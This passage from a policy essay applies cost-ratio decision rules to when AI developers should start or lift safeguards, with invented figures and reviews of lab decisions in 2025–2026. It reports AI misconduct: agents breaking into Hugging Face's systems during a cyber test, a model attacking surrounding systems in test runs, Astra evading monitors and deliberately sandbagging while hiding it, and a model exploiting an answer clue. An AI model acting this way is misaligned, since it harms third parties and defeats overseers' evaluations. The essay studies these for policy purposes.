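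This is a reasonable compromise between people who disagree about the ratio, because neither side can complain of a larger mistake than the other. But the trigger then depends only on the ends of the range. If the developer used 0.08 and 4,200 as the ends, the trigger would fall to about 28, even though the true ratio is very unlikely to be near either. Somebody who wanted an earlier trigger could get one by proposing a higher upper limit.

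An even more cautious developer could minimise its largest expected loss instead of its largest regret. For a fixed early cost, the expected loss is always largest at the highest ratio, so the developer would act as if the ratio were 335 and set the trigger at 28.2, ignoring what it might lose if the ratio were low.

The same approach works when the uncertainty is about the forecast. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* derives the order quantity that minimises the largest regret for a vendor who knows only some features of the demand distribution, such as its mean, its variance or the fact that it has a single peak.

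### Scarf's rule

In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf asked what a shop should do if it knew the mean and standard deviation of demand and nothing else about it. His rule considers every distribution with that mean and standard deviation and chooses the order with the best worst-case result. For a capability threshold with standard deviation s, it gives

safety margin = (s / 2) × (√r − 1/√r)

| Cost ratio r | Margin under a normal forecast, in standard deviations | Scarf's margin, in standard deviations | Normal trigger | Scarf's trigger |
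|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| 19 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 41.0 | 36.1 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 4.92 | 33.1 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 3.09 | 15.8 | 24.2 | below 0 |

At a ratio of 9, the two rules nearly agree. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, report that Scarf found the two answers close for ratios up to 19. Above 19, they diverge quickly. Under a normal forecast, raising the ratio from 19 to 99 lowers the trigger by 8 points. Keeping the ratio at 99 and replacing the normal forecast with Scarf's worst case lowers it by another 30 points. So at high ratios, the choice between the normal forecast and the worst case may matter more than whether the ratio is 20 or 100.

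Critics object that the worst case is unrealistic. At a ratio of 19, it gives a 5 per cent chance that the developer should act at a score of 9.5 and a 95 per cent chance that it should act at 62.7. This forecast has the right mean and standard deviation, but no expert would believe it. Das and colleagues reply that what matters is the trigger the rule produces. They show that Scarf's answer is also the ordinary quantile of a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is smooth but has tails so fat that its variance is infinite. A developer that uses Scarf's rule is thus acting as if it held a very fat-tailed forecast, which may be extreme but is not absurd.

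They also tested mixtures of an ordinary demand distribution and a fat-tailed one. When running out was very costly, the robust order did better than the order based on the ordinary distribution alone, even when the fat-tailed share was small. So if the cost ratio is high, a modest chance of fat tails is enough reason for a developer to be more cautious than an ordinary forecast suggests.

Scarf's rule can change the trigger abruptly near the bottom of the scale. Scores on the invented index cannot fall below zero. If the developer includes this limit in the calculation, the rule sets the trigger at zero for any ratio above about 27, so every model would need the safeguards. At a ratio of 21, raising the standard deviation from 13.1 to 13.2 would move the trigger from about 31.5 to zero, and nobody knows the standard deviation to a tenth of a point. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*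 (2024) criticises rules of this type because their answer can jump after a slight change in the standard deviation. The rule is more useful as a test than as a way to set the trigger. If it gives nearly the same answer as the normal forecast, the shape of the tail doesn't matter much. If the answers are very different, the developer needs to study the tail.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

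Critics of precaution have long predicted that it would lead to a trigger of zero. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before the science is settled. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

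Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A principle that forbids all such risks therefore forbids every option, including both using a technology and regulating it. People think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some of the risks and ignore others. For example, they notice what a new technology might destroy more readily than what they lose by going without it.

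A strong precautionary rule would stop an AI developer from releasing a model that might help someone attack a power grid. It would also stop the developer from withholding the model, because hospitals might then fail to find flaws in their own networks.

The dilemma objection, as the philosopher Steel calls it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. One common reply is to ignore threats below some minimum level of evidence. Steel rejects this reply because the evidence that the precaution itself would do harm may also meet that minimum. His answer relies on proportionality, which the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* divides into two requirements. A version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for, and it must prefer less costly precautions.

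In the invented example, a rule against trillion-dollar disasters can recommend filters that cost $20 million a month without contradicting itself, because the filters could not cause a disaster on that scale. It might contradict itself if it recommended a ten-year pause for the whole industry, since delaying medical progress could also be a disaster. The developer would then have to compare the two harms instead of applying the rule to only one of them.

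The quantile rule makes that comparison from the start. The developer acts only if the probability of danger is at least 1/(1 + r), a minimum that depends on both costs. If safeguards become more expensive, r falls and the minimum rises. As long as both costs are finite and above zero, the rule never forbids both options.

A worst-case rule is easier to defend when probabilities are truly unknown. Sunstein's 2024 paper discusses a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who built on John Rawls. Gardiner would avoid the worst case if nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable and realistic, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. Sunstein replies that the last condition makes the advice nearly trivial, because real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. He writes that avoiding every worst case from AI would also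 mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

But he still thinks worst-case reasoning has appeal in some cases, depending on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often roughly estimate both without knowing any probabilities. These estimates may favour acting on the worst case when people lose little by guarding against a very large disaster, but not when they lose a lot to avoid a slightly worse outcome.

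Sunstein also recommends breakeven analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they cannot say which figure in that range is most likely. The hypothetical developer can do the same with ratios between 1 and 335. With a normal forecast, a model that scores above 60 should have the safeguards at every ratio in the range, and a model that scores below 28 should not have them at any. The choice of ratio matters only for models that score between 28 and 60.

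According to the review of Steel's book, his approach could count the same harm two or three times, because scientists would lean towards caution when they assess a technology and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the result. A developer can make the same mistake by combining a pessimistic forecast, the highest plausible late cost and Scarf's rule. It is better to use the best available forecast and unbiased averages, so that caution enters only through the cost ratio.

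Some people may also be unable to put the two costs on one scale. They may think that no amount of delayed research is comparable with deaths in an attack, which would make the ratio undefined rather than unknown. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, and *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his argument to situations where people cannot rank all outcomes by likelihood or value. Even if a precautionary rule is incoherent in those situations, that would not make a cost ratio any easier to find.

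### Starting different safeguards at different times

A developer can avoid relying on a single cost ratio by giving each safeguard its own trigger. Suppose the invented developer has three safeguards, each of which would prevent a third of the $417 million a month in avoidable harm. The safeguards' costs are also invented.

| Safeguard | Early cost per month | Cost ratio | Trigger on test scores |
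|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records and watching for suspicious accounts | $0.14 million | 999 | 24 |
| Filters on hacking requests | $1.4 million | 99 | 33 |
| Access only for vetted users | $15.4 million | 9 | 45 |

The developer would start keeping records nine months before it switched on the filters, and would restrict access about a year after that. If it had to start all three together, the combined ratio would be about 25 and the trigger about 40. Records and filters would then start too late, and access restrictions too early. Separate triggers reduce the expected loss by about 15 per cent, from $425 million to $362 million.

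The order of the safeguards is also more certain than any of the triggers. The probability and cost of a disaster affect all three ratios equally, so an error in either moves all the triggers in the same direction. If the late cost were five times as high as the developer thought, the triggers would be about 19, 27 and 37, but the developer would still start with records and finish with vetting. The order depends on how much harm each safeguard prevents per dollar, which engineers can partly measure.

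Early, cheap safeguards can also produce evidence. In the invented example, the developer would have 21 months of records on how people tried to misuse its models before it had to decide on vetting. These records could narrow the forecast enough to change the last trigger.

Google took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. A model reaches the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm. Another level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. The aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a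 post that Google updated when it added the levels.

A tracked level also requires a lighter response than a critical one. At both levels, Google must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model, but it has to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is low enough) only at a critical level. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, the subject of the invented example.

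A tracked level marks where a smaller harm begins, whereas Google's alert thresholds give early warning of the severe harm. A tracked level therefore has its own danger level and needs its own safety margin, which Google has not published.

A 2026 proposal would add intermediate warning levels for biological weapons because developers cannot ethically test whether a model can take someone all the way to a working weapon. They need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not. Honest evaluators will therefore tend to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

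The proposed levels would depend on results that a developer can collect, such as how quickly trial participants complete a task or how much human correction they need. The developer would decide in advance which results call for which protections. If a model removed one of the main obstacles, the developer would have to respond or explain why not, even if other obstacles remained.

The proposal does not say what the levels should be, and choosing them would be hard. Models already do well at planning, so they could reach a level tied to it years before they reach the danger level. That would be acceptable for a safeguard with a cost ratio of 999, which should start when the chance of danger is only 0.1 per cent. But reaching the planning level would be too weak a reason to restrict biologists' access.

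### The value of keeping options open

A reversible choice is worth more to the developer than an otherwise equal irreversible one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, using the example of building on unspoilt land. If people will later learn more about the land's value, building now has an easily overlooked drawback, because they will no longer be able to use that knowledge.

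Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing would bring $100 million in benefits if the model is safe and a net loss of $1.5 billion if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $1.5 billion, or $20 million, so it looks worthwhile.

Now suppose the company could wait six months, lose $10 million of the benefits, and then know whether the model was dangerous. It would publish only a safe model, so the expected value of waiting would be 0.95 × $90 million, or $85.5 million. Even if the six months gave it only an even chance of spotting a dangerous model, the expected value of waiting would be $48 million. The company should wait, although publishing now also has a positive expected value.

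The argument usually favours starting safeguards early, because a developer can switch off a filter but cannot recover stolen weights. It does not favour every kind of caution, since a company that pauses for a year may permanently lose researchers and customers. Waiting for information can also be reckless. Sunstein quotes American government guidance that suggests deferring a decision when data are lacking, but he warns that delay has drawbacks. A regulator that waits for better evidence while people use an unprotected model leaves them exposed.

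The benefit of a delay also depends on whether anyone learns anything during it. If the developer has no trial planned and keeps no records, it may be as uncertain after six months as it was before. A delay should come with a plan for what to measure and a date for the next decision.

### When to lift a safeguard

A safeguard that started early should stop if new evidence makes it unnecessary. Under the quantile rule, the safeguard should stay in place only while the probability that danger has begun is above 1/(1 + r).

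In the invented example, a model with a true capability of 60 needs safeguards at a cost ratio of 9, because the 15.9 per cent chance that danger has begun is above the 10 per cent limit. As calculated earlier, a year of wide use without visible harm could reduce that chance to 8.6 per cent, which seems low enough to lift the safeguards.

However, the calculation assumed that people had used the model without safeguards. If safeguards were running and cut the chance that a dangerous model would cause visible harm from 50 to 25 per cent, a year without visible harm would reduce the probability that the model is dangerous only to 12.4 per cent. The developer should then keep the safeguards. The better a safeguard works, the less its developer can learn from the absence of harm. Records of what people attempted are more informative, because an attack leaves evidence even when a filter blocks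 it.

Switching safeguards on and off also has a cost. Suppose that lifting and later restoring them would cost as much as one month of running them needlessly, and that the developer will review the decision after six months. At a ratio of 9, the expected saving from lifting them covers that cost only if the probability of danger is below about 8.3 per cent, so a probability of 8.6 per cent would be too high. The limit for lifting the safeguards is therefore lower than the limit for starting them. The gap between the two limits also prevents the developer from reversing its decision after every small shift in the forecast.

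Google's framework lists several reasons to relax protections. The company may recommend a lower level of security if a model is no more capable than other public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing its weights outweigh the risks. It may also accept weaker safeguards against a type of misuse if the record shows that few people attempt it. All of these reasons are relevant to the late cost, but the framework doesn't quantify any of them. Since a company gains financially from lifting a safeguard, its decision to do so would be more convincing if it had written down what evidence would justify the decision before it had that evidence.

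## What labs' precautionary decisions in 2025 and 2026 imply about the cost ratio

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a cost ratio, but their decisions put bounds on it. Under the quantile rule, a company that uses a safeguard when the probability of danger is p must have a ratio of at least (1 − p)/p. If it declines to act at that probability, its ratio is at most that value. When p is 5 per cent, the bound is 19.

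An outsider needs to know p to use this, and neither company gave a probability when it announced the decisions described here. Each bound on a company's cost ratio therefore depends on the probability we assume the company held. Lower bounds are easier to find than upper ones, because companies publicise the safeguards they add and rarely announce the ones they considered and rejected.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

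In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary protections, called ASL-2. It judged the model to be well below the threshold for ASL-3, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it expected later models to come close, so before it had results for its next most advanced model, it decided to launch that model under ASL-3 even if tests had not yet shown a need.

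The results for that model, Claude Opus 4, gave the forecast some support. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of removing them.

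Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed on ASL-2 because its gains were smaller. If the cost ratio was the same for both models, the two decisions give a lower and an upper bound on it. If Anthropic put the chance of having crossed the threshold at 20 per cent for Opus 4 and 1 per cent for Sonnet 4, the ratio was between 4 and 99. If the chances were 5 and 0.5 per cent, it was between 19 and 199.

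Even a high lower bound on the cost ratio would not prove that Anthropic was very worried about acting late, because it had another reason to act early. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that starting early let the company develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them. Suppose this practice offset half the cost of needless safeguards. Acting at a 10 per cent probability that the safeguards were needed would then imply that a late month was at least 4.5 times as costly as an early one, instead of 9 times. The visible cost was modest. Anthropic reported "moderate" extra computing and some false alarms, along with more than 100 security controls.

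Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' odds of success. If Anthropic had initially seen a 20 per cent chance that Opus 4 doubled those odds and an 80 per cent chance that it had no effect, the trial would have lowered the chance of doubling only to about 14 per cent. Keeping the safeguards at that probability would imply a cost ratio of at least 6. Anthropic kept them and was still improving them in February 2026.

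The provisional wording also made it harder to hold Anthropic to its other promises. The online post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment, but one reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept that commitment, since the company had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

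OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described the agent as having rated "high" without mentioning that the rating was precautionary.

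If OpenAI thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the agent had reached the threshold, its cost ratio for these safeguards was at least 9. If it thought the chance was 30 per cent, the ratio was at least 2.3, which would suggest little caution.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still treating its best model as High on a precautionary basis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, gives results for four tests of laboratory knowledge. For each test, OpenAI had set a score that would suggest the model had reached the High level, in most cases the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

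| Test | Score suggesting High | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four tests. It passed a third only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, in case the model was withholding an answer it knew. This cautious scoring makes "cannot rule out" more likely to apply as OpenAI trains its models to refuse more. Testing a version trained not to refuse would measure the model's abilities more directly, and OpenAI did this for the Critical level. OpenAI also thought that models might now be doing too well on two of the four tests for the results to be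 useful, and that further laboratory trials could still change its conclusion.

The biology safeguards now block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 99 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

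### Planning for High cyber capability, December 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI took precautions for models it had not yet finished, telling Axios that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI set up an advisory group of security specialists and was privately testing a tool that helps software makers find flaws. It did not yet consider the danger overwhelming, and Fouad Matin of OpenAI thought that defenders would easily catch the kind of prolonged brute-force attack these models made possible.

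In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, having prepared only about two months in advance. By September it had retired its capture-the-flag test because models had become too good at it.

This decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs harm to the public, because a company without safeguards would have to delay a model that turned out to be High, and would lose sales. Suppose that needless preparation costs $5 million and that being unprepared would cost the company $45 million in delays. The company should prepare once the probability that the model will be High reaches 10 per cent, even if it gives no weight to the harm from an attack.

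### Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model it released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic put protections in place against both kinds of weapons.

We can infer almost nothing about the ratio from the decision on known weapons, because a company that is 90 per cent sure of danger should act even if a month of acting too late costs only a ninth as much as a month of acting too early. The decision on novel weapons is more informative, because Anthropic acted although it thought the model was below the threshold. If it saw a 5 per cent chance that it was wrong, it treated a late month as at least 19 times as costly as an early one. However, that ratio could be high because acting early cost little. A filter for known weapons already blocks many of the questions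 that someone designing a new one would ask, so extending it may have added little cost.

Applying safeguards to a model that is probably below a threshold is consistent with the quantile rule, so a company's safeguards are better evidence of its caution than its conclusion about whether the model reached the threshold.

Anthropic relaxed its biology filters two months later, and lifting a safeguard puts an upper bound on the cost ratio. If Anthropic saw a 1 per cent chance that the requests it now allows would be dangerous, it treated wrongly allowing them as at most 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking them. But at least part of the change came from a better filter, so Anthropic may not have accepted any extra risk. It disrupted suspicious research in September, but even that has not settled how dangerous the model is.

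### Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work with software tools. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risks.

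During its partial pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August. Its leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure. Whether the partial pause met the framework's requirement for a halt depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI has not publicly given that date.

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. But part of the slowdown came from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. The two-week training pause followed that incident, so an outsider who attributed the whole slowdown to uncertainty about Astra would overestimate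 OpenAI's caution.

If OpenAI acted on a 10 per cent chance that the precaution was needed, its decision implies that acting too late would cost at least nine times as much as acting too early. The more expensive the precaution, the greater the implied harm. A filter costing $5 million a month would imply at least $45 million a month in avoidable harm, and a slowdown costing $100 million a month would imply at least $900 million.

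Further tests soon supported the precaution. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no guidance on how to attack. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

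It was still debatable whether Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires working attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems, or entirely new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its tests. OpenAI could have cited those results to avoid the Critical label, but it published them and applied the label.

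OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. Ordinary users got limited cyber functions, and a small group of vetted defenders got more. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 per cent under the vetted defenders' access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

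OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on several improvements. When tested with attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, whereas Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and later added a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability.

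The release puts an upper limit on how cautious OpenAI was. Suppose another month's delay would have cost the company and its users $500 million. By going ahead, OpenAI acted as if that month would have reduced the chance of a $200 billion disaster by at most 0.25 percentage points. That may well be right, since the extra month might have improved the safeguards very little. OpenAI has not published an estimate that would let anyone check.

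### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

A company that "cannot rule out" danger thinks the probability of danger is above some negligible level, but the phrase does not reveal that level, so it is compatible with a cost ratio of 999 or 2.3. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, contains a similar criticism of the safeguards, that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

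The wording is practical because it lets a company act before its experts agree on a number. OpenAI slowed work on Astra based on preliminary results, almost four weeks before it was confident enough to apply the Critical label. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent those weeks using a dangerous model under weaker controls.

Developers learn little from a test once nearly every new model passes it. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and every dangerous model would pass its test. If only 20 per cent of harmless models pass, a failure rules out danger and a pass raises the probability to 36 per cent. If 95 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 10.5 per cent. The developer still cannot rule out danger, and its decision now depends on the probability it started with.

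At a cost ratio of 9, the safeguards would still be justified, because 10.5 per cent is above the limit of 10 per cent. At a ratio of 4, the limit is 20 per cent and they would not be justified. A developer whose only stated reason is that it cannot rule out danger would use them at either ratio, and for every later model.

Anthropic describes this position in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. A company that must show its model is safe will add safeguards at the start of the zone, while one that waits for proof of danger will add them at the end or later.

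Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can last a long time in biology. Anthropic first reported that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 in May 2025, and it still described the evidence as ambiguous nine months later. With Astra's cyber capability, OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. Testers can let a model attack a real browser in a closed laboratory and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot run the same kind of test with a biological weapon. A vague rule is therefore most harmful in biology, where the uncertainty may outlast several generations of models.

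Deliberate underperformance could widen the zone further. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it hides abilities without being told to. But if OpenAI took "cannot rule out" literally, it could hardly use a low test score to rule out a dangerous ability in Astra.

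OpenAI does not take it literally. In the same month that it labelled Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it decided that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology, because Astra had scored below the relevant level on all four current tests. This could be a sensible use of the quantile rule. A Critical label in biology could require another halt in development, so acting too early would cost a lot, and a higher probability of danger might be tolerable. An outsider would need to know what probability OpenAI was willing to accept to judge whether it was right.

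### When companies change the rules

A company can easily keep a rule that applies to every new model if the safeguards are cheap. But if the rule requires a pause, the company has a strong reason to change it or to decide that its model has not reached the threshold. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic believed its earlier rules gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, because doing so could require very costly protections or even a pause.

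Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that a company pausing alone may fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning. They note that the old policy already had an exception if rivals did not take similar precautions, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

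The same revision raised the threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's previous policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic ruled out that ability in Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nine months later, it replaced the threshold with one it had previously used for the next level up, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic therefore no longer has to tell the public when a model can do the entry-level job.

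Companies have also dropped whole categories of risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI had already written that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole, and that it would continue to ban political manipulation and investigate misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and argued that the need for society to act did not excuse OpenAI from acting.

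OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Anthropic removed both from its policy in 2026, along with a reference to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not explain why. Its restricted release of Mythos Preview two months later showed that a company can still be cautious about a danger its policy no longer covers, but outsiders then have no written standard to hold it to.

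A company that changes its tests is harder to judge. In 2026, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added one more. It published the new passing levels, which it called preliminary, in the same document as Astra's results. Astra scored below all of them. On one test, in which a model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function, the passing level was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. An outsider cannot tell from this whether OpenAI would have set the same levels without knowing the scores.

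There are good reasons to believe that OpenAI did not replace the tests to avoid an inconvenient result. It had started work on the replacements before it tested Astra, and it explained what was wrong with the old tests. In one, some versions of the model had found a clue to the number of correct answers in the name of a computer setting. OpenAI also reported Astra's scores on the old tests one last time. They were 0 and 11 per cent, far below the old passing levels of 30 and 90 per cent, so the change did not alter the verdict. Any company that revises a threshold could likewise publish the result under both the old and new rules.

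OpenAI was less careful with its safeguards for Critical models. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, less than 17 months after the framework was published, and OpenAI decided what protections were sufficient while the model's release was pending. Knowing what Astra could do may have helped OpenAI choose better protections, but it also knew what each further week of delay would cost.

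Some revisions have made policies stricter. In 2026 Anthropic added a category for sabotage by its own models, and its risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally. It promised to keep ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, but the commitments it gave up were the expensive ones, including the strongest security and the implied pause. A company following the quantile rule would do much the same, since it would start more expensive responses later, but so would a company that only wanted to avoid the expense. Outsiders could tell the two apart if the company had written down, before testing the model, what each response would cost and how likely danger would have to be to justify it.

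## How a regulator's threshold should differ from a lab's

A company that applies the quantile rule in its own interest will usually set its trigger later than the public would want. It bears most of the cost of acting too early. Only part of the cost of acting too late reaches it, through lawsuits, departing customers and a lower share price, and the rest falls on people who may never have used its products. The cost ratio that the company sees is

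private ratio = social ratio × (share of the late cost it bears / share of the early cost it bears)

The social ratio counts everyone's costs. Suppose it is 99, and the company bears the whole cost of acting early but would pay for only 5 per cent of the harm from acting late. Its private ratio is then 4.95. With the invented forecast of the test score at which to act (mean 60, standard deviation 11.6), the company would set its trigger at 48.9 instead of 33.1. The safeguards would start 16 months later, and the chance that they start too late would rise from 1 to 17 per cent.

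| Share of the harm the company pays for | Private ratio | Trigger on test scores | Society's expected loss, as a multiple of the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 60.1 | 15.1 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 48.9 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 19.8 | 40.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 36.2 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 99 | 33.1 | 1 |

A lab could plausibly pay for as little as 5 per cent of the damage from the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt before it could pay more than that.

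Companies also ignore some of the early cost. In the invented example, $8 million of the $20 million a month is lost benefits to users, so the company bears $12 million. If it would pay for 5 per cent of the $417 million late cost, its private ratio is 1.7 and its trigger is 56.0. If it bore the whole early cost, its trigger would be 59.7. Ignoring users' losses therefore makes the company a little more cautious, but still far less cautious than it should be, since the social ratio of 21 gives a trigger of 40.5.

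Part of a company's early cost is not a loss to the public. Suppose $4 million of its lost profit comes from customers who move to an equally good and careful rival. The public's early cost is then $16 million, the social ratio is 26 and the trigger falls to 39.3. A rule that binds every company also reduces this private loss, because customers who dislike the filters can't avoid them by switching companies.

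The late cost also depends on other developers. A serious attack may harm rivals' customers, and governments may respond by restricting the whole industry, but the company that caused the attack has little reason to count either loss. Safeguards also prevent more harm when every developer has them, because an attacker turned away by one company cannot then try another. Anterola and colleagues quote Google's acknowledgement that its framework will effectively reduce the risk to society only if other developers provide similar protection. If a common rule doubled the harm prevented in the invented example, the social ratio would be 42 and the trigger 37.0. A regulator should therefore estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent across the industry.

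### Liability, insurance and mandated margins

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would bring the private ratio closer to the social one. Judging by the table, even partial liability could be useful, because a company that expects to pay for half of the harm sets nearly the right trigger. But victims would have to trace an attack to a particular model, and if they could do this only half the time, the company's expected share would fall by half. Bankruptcy limits the share further. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem", in which people who cannot pay for the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.

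Compulsory insurance can provide money for damages beyond a company's own assets, and an insurer can require safeguards as a condition of cover. American nuclear operators have had such a system since 1957. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. That gives every operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. But $16 billion would cover only 1.6 per cent of a disaster costing $1 trillion. An AI insurer would also have to set its premiums using the same uncertain forecasts that developers have, and the premiums would give a developer no reason to start safeguards sooner unless they depended on the start date.

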